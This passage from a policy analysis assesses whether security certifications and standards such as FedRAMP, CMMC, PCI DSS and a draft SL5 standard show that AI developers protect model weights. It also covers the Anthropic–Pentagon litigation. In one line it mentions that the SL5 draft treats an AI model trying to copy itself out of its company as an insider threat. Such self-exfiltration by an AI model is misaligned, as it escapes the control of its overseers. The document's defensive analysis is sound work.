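Lin made her injunction against the government permanent and refused its request for a short delay, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. He works for a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, but the concern is reasonable. A commander planning an operation needs to know in advance whether a tool will do what he asks, whatever the supplier's motives for restricting it.

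A similar argument prevailed in the second case. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold Hegseth's designation of Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority accepted that Anthropic may have "noble intentions", but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would add more. They also cited times Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The judges had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case, since the second law does not require the supplier to have a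 bad motive.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

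Whichever side wins, the case is very weak evidence of how well Anthropic protects its weights. An intruder or rogue employee who altered a model during training could do the same damage that Michael described, but his memorandum was about the company's leaders, and better security for the training cluster would not have addressed that concern.

Other parts of the government continued working with Anthropic during the dispute. In April 2026 the company was briefing officials on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it, according to press reports cited by Judge Lin. The National Security Agency is responsible for protecting the government's most sensitive networks, so its use of Mythos makes it harder to interpret the Pentagon's ban as an official judgment that Anthropic is insecure, though it doesn't prove that the company is secure.

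### The objections to xAI's award

xAI's award attracted criticism from the start. Its Grok chatbot had just made headlines for promoting Nazi ideology, and SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon aims to bolster national security with major investments* (2025) called xAI perhaps the more surprising choice among the four companies. In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth to explain the award. She cited Grok's offensive and inaccurate answers, and the possibility that Elon Musk's earlier role in government had given his companies an improper advantage.

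The department had justified all four awards by saying they would broaden its experience with frontier AI and help the companies understand national security needs. That explains why it wanted several suppliers, but it doesn't address the complaints about Musk or about Grok's reliability.

These objections, like the Pentagon's complaints about Anthropic, are not about theft. A chatbot can produce vile answers even when its weights are well guarded. An episode like Grok's does raise the security question of who can change a deployed model's instructions or training and who reviews those changes. Outsiders can't answer that question from the chatbot's output or from the contract's $200 million ceiling.

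### The security framework that Congress has ordered

Defense contracts could become better evidence of how well AI developers are protected. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, requires the Defense Department to write a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it acquires. The department must then add the framework to its procurement regulations and to CMMC, its program for checking contractors' cybersecurity. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) says the requirements will apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department.

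The word "develop" could matter. FedRAMP's scope rule can leave out a research copy of the weights that never reaches the government service, but a framework for companies that develop AI might extend to the clusters where they train it, depending on how the Pentagon drafts the requirements. The law describes their purpose as reducing risks "to the Department of Defense from the use of such technologies", as quoted in Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*. A narrow reading would again protect the customer without addressing the developer's own losses. The Pentagon also has to weigh the costs of its requirements against their benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), a summary in a database of AI policy documents.

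A companion provision requires a security policy for the AI that the department itself uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists the dangers the policy must address, including counterfeit parts, data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data), jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and unauthorized access. The list names methods of attack but doesn't specify how capable an attacker the defenses should withstand. A student and a foreign intelligence service could both attempt a jailbreak or try to log in without permission. If the eventual requirements don't specify the attacker's capability either, a contractor could comply with defenses that stop only unskilled attackers.

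The policy was due by June 16, 2026, 180 days after the act, and a report on threats and defenses by August 31, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The awards of July 2025 predate the act, and the Pentagon signed its agreements for classified networks in May 2026, before the policy was due. These contracts are therefore not evidence that a developer meets the new requirements, unless the parties later amended them to include those requirements.

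The choice of contract could also weaken the framework. The Pentagon has to write the framework into its procurement regulations, but agreements known as "other transactions" are largely exempt from those regulations. A future agreement like OpenAI's might therefore include the requirements only if both sides agreed to them. Even a binding clause is weak evidence if nobody checks compliance. Freshfields says some defense contractors accepted earlier security requirements without spending the time and money needed to understand and meet them.

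Congress may add to these rules. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, a subcommittee draft for the following year's act, includes a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities to the department. The reporting program could give officials a record of actual security failures to consult when they choose a supplier, if rapid deployment leaves enough time to review it.

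## What the standards say about state attackers

Congress told the Pentagon to write security requirements for AI but did not specify how capable an attacker the requirements should stop. NIST, whose SP 800-53 catalog underlies FedRAMP, did publish the assumptions it used to choose the controls for each baseline. Those assumptions leave out both disloyal employees and the kind of attacker that states employ.

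### The threats outside NIST's baselines

NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B, 2020) assigns controls from the catalog to the Low, Moderate and High baselines. It assumes, for example, that several people use each system, that the system is on a network, and that the organization has the resources to implement the controls. It also lists conditions that the baselines do not address, including the presence of insider threats and advanced persistent threats within the organization. An advanced persistent threat is a skilled and well-funded attacker, often a state, who breaks in, stays hidden and adapts to the defenders. NIST says an organization with either kind of threat is likely to need additional controls.

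The baselines still offer some protection against insiders and states. All three require an organization to screen staff before giving them access and to follow a procedure when they leave. The High baseline also requires it to protect equipment from tampering and to screen outside developers. NIST says it considered the nature of threats as far as it could, but it treats the baselines as a starting point that each organization should adjust to its own risks. Even the High baseline may not be enough for an organization that expects attacks by insiders or state hackers, and a frontier developer has good reason to expect both.

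A system can require the High baseline because an outage would be catastrophic, even if a leak would do only moderate harm. An agency rates the possible harm from a leak, from corrupted data and from an outage, and the highest of the three ratings determines the baseline. NIST's reason for using the highest is that a failure of one kind usually leads to the others.

The catalog does contain controls for insiders and state attackers, and NIST updated its fourth revision partly to reflect both. But many of these controls are not in any baseline, including searching for intruders who have evaded existing defenses, analyzing traffic for covert data theft, and preventing exfiltration, the unauthorized transfer of data out of a system. NIST treats an insider-threat program as a measure for the whole organization, separate from the baselines. FedRAMP adds some controls to NIST's lists, so its High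 baseline may include some that NIST's lacks.

US intelligence officials have addressed insider threats with overlays, which are sets of additions and adjustments to a baseline. *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, includes one for ordinary computer systems. It starts from the lowest sensitivity rating and lists controls that apply to every system. Under this approach, even systems whose data is not especially sensitive need protection from insiders, and choosing a higher baseline doesn't provide all of it.

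### SP 800-172 and the Pentagon's CMMC levels

NIST faced the same limitation in SP 800-171, which sets requirements for government contractors that keep controlled unclassified information on their own systems. NIST derived these requirements largely from the Moderate baseline, so they were not designed around advanced persistent threats. But foreign intelligence services have strong reasons to steal the technical data that contractors hold on weapons and other military programs.

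In 2021 NIST therefore published SP 800-172, a supplement for information connected with critical programs or especially valuable assets. Its 35 additional requirements are designed to counter advanced persistent threats. They are meant to make the first break-in harder and, on the assumption that a capable attacker will sometimes get in, to limit the damage and help the organization keep working. A contractor might have to search its networks for hidden intruders, isolate important systems, or require two people to approve a critical operation. An agency decides which requirements to put in a contract.

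The Pentagon's CMMC program has three levels that reflect this division.

| CMMC level | What the contractor has to meet | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic safeguards | The contractor |
| 2 | The 110 requirements in Revision 2 of SP 800-171 | The contractor or an accredited assessor, depending on the contract |
| 3 | Everything in Level 2, plus 24 requirements from SP 800-172 | Defense Department assessors |

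A CMMC Level 3 assessment would be better evidence of resistance to states than a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. NIST wrote Level 3's extra requirements with state attackers in mind, and government staff check them. But Level 3 leaves out SP 800-172's requirement for two-person approval, which would make it harder for a single corrupt engineer to copy a model. CMMC also covers only the systems that hold or protect the government's information, so a developer could reach Level 3 without an assessor looking at how it stores model weights, unless the weights counted as such information or sat on the same systems.

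### Where RAND places the existing standards

RAND's recommendations for protecting weights combine existing government standards with other measures. At SL3, the level for defending against crime syndicates and insiders, RAND calls for SP 800-171 or an equivalent. At SL4, the level for defending against standard operations by leading state agencies, it includes FedRAMP High. At SL5, it recommends protection equal to that for Top Secret compartmented information, which only cleared people approved for a particular subject can access.

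For SL4, RAND recommends applying the FedRAMP High standard to the weights, but a FedRAMP assessment can leave out the developer's research copy. A developer with a FedRAMP High product has therefore not necessarily reached SL4. To follow the recommendation, a developer would have to apply the High controls to every system that stores or uses the weights, including systems that no government customer will use.

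FedRAMP High is also only one of many measures at SL4. RAND calls for isolated storage for the weights, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave, as well as confidential computing and four independent layers of security. If a state attacker has a 30% chance of defeating any one layer, and the layers are independent, its chance of defeating all four is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. But if one administrator can switch off all four layers, an attacker can defeat them all by recruiting that administrator. An assessor who checked each layer separately could find all four working and miss this shared weakness.

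RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that basic controls are still an important part of the defense. Some considered the SL3 measures sufficient against every attacker. If they are right, an audit of SP 800-171 that covered the weights would be much stronger evidence of resistance to states than the SL4 list implies, though the other SL3 measures would still need checking. Fourteen of the 32 people RAND interviewed worked for frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. These fourteen knew the systems better than most outsiders, but their employers would have to pay for stricter measures. RAND's estimates of what each class of attacker can do are rough averages, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attack methods. Nobody has settled this disagreement by experiment, so it would be unwise to rely on the most optimistic view.

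### A draft standard for SL5

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into requirements. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the first draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft therefore focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and new chips.

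The standard is an overlay on SP 800-53, with 43 controls in 10 families. It uses NIST's wording and adds instructions for AI developers. Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 needs many controls not in their draft, including most in existing high-security baselines. They plan to build the complete version on the Defense Department's requirements for IL6, which they say already incorporate FedRAMP High. So work on an authorization could give a developer a head start on SL5, if the developer extended the same controls to its own weights.

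Thirty-three of the 43 SL5 controls belong to the five families that cover personnel, purchasing, communications, system integrity and supply chains. According to NIST's tables, 18 of these are already in its High baseline and 15 are not. Even when a control is in the High baseline, the SL5 version is usually stricter, because NIST leaves many details to the organization.

| Subject | In NIST's High baseline? | NIST's requirement | What the SL5 draft adds |
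|---|---|---|---|
| Staff screening | Yes | Screen people before giving them access, and again under conditions the organization chooses | A long background questionnaire, and new checks every 13 to 18 months |
| Signed software | Yes | Check the digital signatures of software the organization selects | Check all code that runs on the AI chips holding the most sensitive weights |
| Encryption between sites | Yes | Encrypt data in transit | Two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers |
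| Preventing exfiltration | No | Prevent it, and test this as often as the organization chooses | A hardware limit on outgoing data |
| Separating hardware | No | Use hardware to separate parts of a system that the organization selects | AI chips that the computer around them cannot spy on |

The standard assumes that staff will develop and train the model on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the most sensitive weights stay in "weight enclaves", smaller isolated areas that contain only the software needed to use them. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave. They have to test and sign code before running it there, but they can experiment more freely elsewhere on the network.

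This design suits a company that uses its best model internally. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer close to automating its own AI research. The SL5 network has no publicly accessible parts, so it doesn't suit a public chatbot. A developer that also sold access to the model over the internet would need to keep a less protected copy outside the network.

The standard also covers more than RAND's report, which deals only with the theft, copying or imitation of weights. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect research secrets, stop attackers from poisoning training data and keep the systems available. They treat an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider, although the draft has no measures specifically for that threat.

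### Limiting how fast data can leave

Monitoring software looks for suspicious transfers over a system's network connections, but a state attacker may be able to hide a transfer or disable the software. The SL5 draft therefore requires hardware that limits the total rate at which data can leave each weight enclave. This limits the speed of a theft even if nobody notices it.

The limit works because weights are much larger than the text a model produces. According to RAND, frontier models need terabytes of storage. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the number of seconds needed to copy it is 8 trillion divided by the number of bits that can leave each second. The last column of the table shows how much useful output could leave instead, assuming that each token takes four bytes.

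| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte | Text that could leave instead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 310 million tokens per second |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 310,000 tokens per second |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 31,000 tokens per second |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 3,100 tokens per second |

At 1 megabit per second, many researchers could still use the model, but a thief would need about three months of uninterrupted access to all of the outgoing capacity. The thief could store each weight less precisely, which might reduce the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality, and cut the time to 23 days. If the company had four enclaves with copies of the same model, a thief with access to all of them could take a different quarter from each. Both methods together would cut the time to less than six days.

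The draft requires each company to calculate the limit from the size of its models and the attackers it expects. The company must also track how much data leaves and check it for hidden messages. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks, which someone could steal or copy. The rule could also make it impractical to train one model at several sites, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question.

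NIST's catalog has a control on preventing exfiltration, but it doesn't require a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. A company could meet it with monitoring software and occasional tests. If an assessor reports only that the company met this control, a reader can't tell whether a state attacker would need minutes or months to copy the model.

### Encryption devices from two suppliers

An SL5 network can connect offices and data centers in different cities, so some data travels over cables that an attacker could tap. NIST's High baseline requires encryption for data in transit, and a single good encryption device at each end could meet that requirement. The SL5 draft requires at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies.

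The second device is there in case the first has a flaw that only an intelligence service knows about. A state that finds a flaw in one supplier's product, or pays one of the supplier's engineers to create one, would still have to get through the other supplier's encryption. Two devices from the same supplier would offer much less protection, because both might have the same flaw. Even different suppliers might buy the same vulnerable chip or copy the same faulty code, so an assessor would have to check what is inside the devices as well as who supplied them.

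Thiergart and colleagues took this idea from the National Security Agency, which calls it the "Rule of Two". They are not sure it is sufficient, and they ask in their draft whether several encryption devices in a row can adequately protect a long-distance connection against a state at all.

### AI chips that don't trust their own computer

AI models run on specialized chips called accelerators, which sit inside an ordinary computer called the host. An attacker who controls the host can often read the accelerator's memory, including the model's weights. The SL5 draft requires an accelerator that can prevent this. The accelerator receives encrypted data through the host and blocks the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting the data. After the calculation, it encrypts the results before letting the host read that memory again. An administrator with full control of the host would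 see only encrypted data.

Existing products fall short of this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area of the host's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code. Commercial products also don't protect against an attacker who physically opens the machine. No current product prevents an attacker from extracting data by combining permitted operations that are each harmless on their own.

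A developer can't fix this with better procedures, because the chip's supplier has to build the security features into the design before manufacturing begins. The draft also asks developers to test a sample of the accelerators they buy, checking that the host cannot read protected memory, that the chip can prove its identity, and that it rejects software without a valid signature.

### Staff vetting and self-certification

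The SL5 draft places every job in one of five sensitivity levels. People at the highest level look after the weights, and at least one of them must take part in every two-person approval of an operation on the weights. Only people at this level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present. The background questionnaire is modeled on the one for government clearances, but a private company can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues think adequate vetting may require the government's help. Clearances could provide some of that help but would not solve the problem for foreign researchers. The draft leaves open how to screen people who are not US citizens.

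The buildings must meet rules based on those for rooms that hold highly classified information, including shielding against the faint radio signals that computers emit. For racks that hold the most sensitive weights, the draft requires those signals to be reduced by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

Under the draft SL5 standard, the company's own security chief decides whether a building meets the rules. The draft leaves open whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. If that isn't settled, a developer's future claim to meet SL5 could have the same weakness as a lenient private audit. The requirements would be much stricter, but outsiders would still have to take the company's word that it had met them.

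Security chiefs and engineers from leading developers helped with the standard. The acknowledgments list OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief and a former chief at Google DeepMind, with a note that none of them necessarily endorses the whole standard. Their participation shows that people responsible for security at these companies know what SL5 requires, but not that the companies have adopted the measures.

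### Estimates of the level developers have reached

Public estimates of developers' security levels are rough and come from experts' general knowledge rather than published inspections. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers might already follow basic industry practices. This is compatible with Thiergart's remark about weights on laptops if security varies between developers, or if a company protects its main storage well but is careless with other copies.

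Developers have probably not reached SL5. If the SL5 draft is right about the shortcomings of commercial accelerators, no company that depends on them fully meets the draft's requirements, and the task force's own target is still at least two years away. It is unclear whether any developer has reached SL3 or SL4. In 2024 RAND judged that adequate security would require investment well beyond the apparent trend if AI systems improved rapidly. Developers may have invested much more since then, but none of the credentials described so far would show that they had spent the money on protecting weights.

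### What stronger evidence would test

An assessment of weight security would have to start with a list of every place the weights exist, including backups and research copies. It would also have to specify which attackers the company was meant to withstand.

The assessors would then try to steal a model. They could put a harmless file the size of the real weights in the same storage and give one of their team an ordinary researcher's account. The team would try to get the file out while the company's security staff worked as usual. Other tests could measure how much data the hardware actually lets through, or check whether one administrator can disable several layers of defense. Such tests provide information that a review of policies can't. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* makes a similar point using the example of a light switch.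 Anyone can see whether the switch turns the light on and off, but not how the manufacturer built it or what else it does behind the wall. NIST says that organizations may need to look more closely behind the wall as advanced persistent threats become a greater danger.

A test team of ten professionals working for several months would match the outside attackers in SL3 but not the 100 specialists behind an SL4 operation, so a company that passed might still lose its weights to a state. Assessors can partly make up for this by starting with advantages that a state might have to work for, such as design documents, a stolen password or control of one computer inside the network. A failure would be easier to interpret than a pass, because a company that loses its weights to ten people would almost certainly lose them to 100.

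Some newer schemes could produce evidence of this kind. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, asks developers of the most advanced models to state which attackers their security is meant to stop. The list must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for states. The code also has measures specifically for unreleased weights, such as keeping a register of where they are stored. These provisions are more relevant than a SOC 2 report or a FedRAMP authorization. But a developer could set a goal that does not include stopping the strongest states, and outsiders would still need to know who had tested its defenses and what they had found.

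The same questions apply to Illinois's audit law, SB 315, and to the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. An outside audit under either would be good evidence of how well a company protects its model weights only if the auditor had to examine the systems that hold them and could test those systems against a capable attacker. If the auditor only had to confirm that the company followed its own safety policy, a company with an undemanding policy could pass easily.

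Some developers have also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company. They could notice problems an annual auditor would miss, such as staff routinely ignoring a security rule when a deadline is near. But evaluators who test a model's behavior may not need access to the systems that store its weights, and may not know how to assess those systems' defenses. For these evaluators to provide evidence about how well the weights are protected from theft, their agreements would have to grant that access, require security specialists on the team, and let them report failures to someone outside the company.

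## Studies and breaches of certified organizations

Assessors need a developer's consent to try to steal its model weights, but researchers have studied credentials in ways that require no such consent. They have built an insecure website to see whether it would pass, searched standards for gaps, and compared certified organizations with others. Most of this work concerns cheaper and simpler credentials than SOC 2 or FedRAMP, but some of the same problems can arise when companies choose and pay their assessors.

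### An insecure shop that passed

Every business that handles card payments must meet PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, which OpenAI lists among its credentials. The largest merchants need an on-site audit, while most small ones only fill in a questionnaire and pass a quarterly remote scan of their website.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested six scanning services. They built an online shop with 35 security flaws, 29 of which a remote scan could detect, and ordered scans as a real merchant would. After each scan they fixed only what the service required, until the shop passed. Payment card industry rules require a merchant to fix 26 of the 29 detectable flaws before a scanning service may certify it.

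All six services certified the shop while it still had major flaws.

| Service | Approved by the industry's council? | Price | Flaws found in the first scan | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

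Services 1 and 4 share a row because service 4 runs its scans on service 1's infrastructure, so a merchant could pay either $495 or $2,995 for essentially the same test. Some services also reported flaws without requiring repairs. For example, they certified the shop even after noticing that its database was open to the internet, which should mean automatic failure. All six services missed two flaws in the login forms that rate 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

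A certificate from service 3 would be almost worthless as evidence, since a shop could get one with 25 of the 29 flaws unfixed. A merchant who wanted to avoid paying for repairs would have good reason to choose that service. However, the sample is small, and the researchers chose reputable-looking services they could afford, so the results don't show how common such leniency is.

Rahaman and colleagues also ran 17 non-disruptive tests on 1,203 live shopping websites. They found that 94% of the sites violated the standard at least once, and 86% had a violation serious enough to disqualify them. This suggests that the industry enforces its standard poorly. The study doesn't show whether certification makes sites safer, because it had no comparison group of sites that the standard didn't apply to.

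The study did not cover on-site audits, in which assessors inspect databases and interview staff, so it provides little evidence of how carefully anyone examined OpenAI's payment systems. It is more relevant to the automated checks that FedRAMP 20x encourages. Software finds only the flaws it is set up to detect, and under 20x the provider mostly decides which flaws those are.

### Gaps in the standards themselves

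A stricter scanning service would have failed the shop, but even a strict assessor may accept a weakness that the standard allows. In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues looked for such weaknesses by assuming that an organization followed a standard exactly and asking what could still go wrong. They examined PCI DSS, the Internal Revenue Service's rules for protecting tax information, and a standard for electric grid operators. The IRS rules draw on the same NIST catalog as FedRAMP.

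Six researchers with an average of 14 years' experience in digital security read the standards line by line, with at least three of them reading each standard. They discarded any issue on which they did not all agree, which left 148. Following some of the requirements would expose data. Others were impossible to enforce, left out necessary steps, or were so vague that a reasonable reader could choose an insecure interpretation.

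The researchers then asked four experts to judge 49 of the issues. Two worked for New York City's Cyber Command, one had helped write the grid standard, and one belonged to the payment card industry's standards council. The experts confirmed 36 issues from their own experience, considered 10 plausible and rejected three. Stevens and colleagues had prioritized the most serious issues, so the 73% confirmation rate may not hold for the other 99. But the experts' jobs depend on these standards, which might have made them reluctant to find fault.

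NIST says its guidelines are not checklists, and an assessor who used judgment could catch many of these problems. But all four experts had seen auditors go through standards line by line. Stevens and colleagues also cite earlier research on organizations that rearranged their networks so that fewer systems would be audited. An AI developer could do the same by moving its research clusters outside an assessment's boundary, though it might also have good security reasons for separating them.

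The study counts weaknesses rather than breaches, and an attacker may never exploit a given weakness. An organization can also do more than a standard requires. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) describes organizations that add their own measures to fill real or perceived gaps.

### Certificates that attract the wrong companies

Lax certification can let untrustworthy companies through, and it can also attract them, an effect economists call adverse selection. A well-known, honest website gains little from a seal of approval because visitors already trust it, while a dishonest one may gain a lot.

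TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year and relied largely on the applicants' own assessments. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites with and without the seal among roughly half a million popular websites. He also looked at a privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau (BBB), which examined applicants in more detail. He judged the sites using the company SiteAdvisor's automated tests for junk mail, unwanted software and scams.

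| Group | Trustworthy sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBB privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBB privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.45, so a visitor who saw the seal should have trusted the site less. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity and type, and when he considered only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

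The BBB result looks better but depends on only three untrustworthy sites out of 287. If BBB sites had been no better than the rest, about seven would have been untrustworthy, and chance alone would have produced three or fewer about 7% of the time. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, BBB sites were untrustworthy more often than the rest, though neither difference was statistically significant. Stricter certification may have worked, but these figures aren't enough to establish that.

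TRUSTe's members also seem to have become less trustworthy over time. None of its 61 certified sites in July 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman didn't know how the sites had behaved in earlier years, so he assumed their behavior had not changed. His explanation is that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, which worse companies could later profit from.

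TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion after an early version of the study appeared. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that all the others had to make changes before they were certified. Even if true, this doesn't contradict Edelman, because a bad site can improve and still be worse than average. A better objection is that TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy and didn't limit how much email a site could send, so a site could obey them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

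Adverse selection is probably weaker among frontier developers. Large customers demand a SOC 2 report from careful and careless suppliers alike, so obtaining one reveals little about a company's motives. The choice of auditor may reveal more, because a company with something to hide has a reason to look for a lenient one. If the allegations against Delve are true, companies that wanted a report without doing the work would have had a reason to choose it.

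### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

The most favorable evidence for certification comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that covers firewalls, secure settings, account access, malware protection, and security updates. For the basic certificate, an organization assesses itself and a certification body reviews its answers. The "Plus" version adds independent tests.

Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), a study for the UK government, cites 2022 insurance data in which organizations with the certificate made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy. The NCSC, the government's cyber security agency, later reported that certified organizations were 92% less likely to claim, citing the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate. The government presented this figure as proof of better security in a speech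 on the scheme's tenth anniversary, and later wrote in a press release that it was "proving it works".

The figures don't prove that, because organizations decide for themselves whether to seek certification. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, fewer than 1% of eligible organizations had a certificate (just over 31,000 of more than 5 million). The certified ones may already have been unusually careful. Most of those in Pye Tait Consulting's survey said they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway. The consultants suggest that such organizations may be more inclined toward security, or overconfident.

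A calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that 0.5% of careful organizations and 5% of careless ones make a claim each year, and that certification has no effect. If 90% of certified organizations are careful but only 20% of the others are, the expected rates are:

Certified: 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.95%

Not certified: 0.2 × 0.5% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.1%

Certified organizations could make 77% fewer claims even if the certificate had changed nothing. Insurance data can also mislead because an organization that gets a free policy with its certificate might forget about it or decide that a small loss is not worth a claim.

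However, selection matters less to a customer choosing between two suppliers than to a government deciding whether to promote the scheme. The government needs to know whether certification *causes* better security. For the customer, it is enough that certified companies tend to be more secure, even if they would have been just as secure without the certificate. The insurance figures are therefore fairly good evidence for the customer, provided the suppliers resemble the organizations in the data.

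Frontier developers don't closely resemble the organizations in these studies, and they face different attackers. Pye Tait Consulting notes that Cyber Essentials does not address advanced, targeted attacks. The NCSC compares the attacks Cyber Essentials is designed to stop to a thief trying a front door to see if it's unlocked. Even if the certificate prevented 92% of insurance claims, it might do almost nothing against an intelligence service that had chosen a particular company.

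The evaluation also surveyed 53 organizations that had an ISO 27001 certificate but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 55%. Some of these organizations may have had good substitutes for the missing controls, but the result is a reason not to assume that a company with an ISO 27001 certificate has every basic safeguard.

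Evidence about suppliers is weaker. In its anniversary speech, the government claimed that organizations have fewer incidents through their suppliers if they require those suppliers to be certified. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, only 8% of Cyber Essentials users had noticed such a reduction, while 57% found it too difficult to judge.

### Why breach rates are hard to compare

One way to evaluate ISO 27001 or SOC 2 would be to compare the breach rates of certified and uncertified companies. In a thesis on ISO 27001, Pandey compared certified and uncertified organizations across 40 major breaches and identified access control, day-to-day security operations and supplier relations as the areas most relevant to preventing breaches. This may help a company decide where to improve, but a sample of breaches can't show whether certified companies have fewer of them. If 10 of the 40 organizations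 were certified, certification would look useful if half of all comparable organizations were certified, but harmful if only a tenth were.

Even with complete figures, business size could distort the comparison. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) found that 24% of large businesses followed ISO 27001, compared with 16% of medium-sized ones. Large businesses were more likely to suffer harm when an incident occurred (30% against 20%), perhaps because they are more attractive targets or notice more. Anyone who ignored size might conclude that ISO 27001 increases the risk of harm, even if it reduces it.

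The order of events can also mislead, because organizations may improve their controls after an incident. The survey follows the same organizations over several years. Among those that had reported a harmful incident at their first interview, the rate of gaining all five Cyber Essentials controls was 2.5 times the rate of losing them. For organizations without an incident, the ratio was 1.1. A researcher who looked at a single year would find good controls at companies with a history of breaches, and might wrongly blame the controls.

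No such pattern appeared for following a recognized standard. Gains were 1.5 or 1.6 times losses, regardless of what incidents an organization had experienced. Harmful incidents seem to prompt organizations to fix their systems more than to adopt a standard. All of this is self-reported, and organizations reported whether they adhered to a standard, not whether they held a certificate.

Undetected breaches also complicate comparisons between certified and uncertified companies. A company that meets a standard may keep better logs and monitor them more closely, so it may detect a larger share of its intrusions. Suppose that 100 certified companies suffer 10 intrusions in a year and notice six, while 100 similar companies without a certificate suffer 15 and notice four. The certified group would report 50% more breaches despite suffering a third fewer intrusions.

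State attackers make the undercount worse because they usually want to stay hidden. A criminal who demands a ransom has to tell the victim, and customers eventually complain about stolen card numbers. An intelligence service that copies model weights can use them in private, and the developer keeps its own copy, so nothing is visibly missing. Insurance claims and breach statistics are therefore much better evidence of resistance to criminals than to states, and a developer's clean record is only weak evidence that no state has stolen its models.

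### Breaches at Target and Microsoft

According to Stevens and colleagues, auditors certified the American retailer Target as compliant with PCI DSS in September 2013, and the company was breached that November. Thieves obtained the details of 40 million payment cards. Rahaman and colleagues attribute the theft to insecure practices within Target's internal networks. Unlike the online shop in their experiment, Target was large enough to need an on-site audit.

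Target may have let its security slip after the audit. Stevens and colleagues report that many organizations do compliance work just before an inspection and then neglect it until the next one. If that happened at Target, the auditors might have been right in September, but the certificate would still have misled anyone who relied on it in November.

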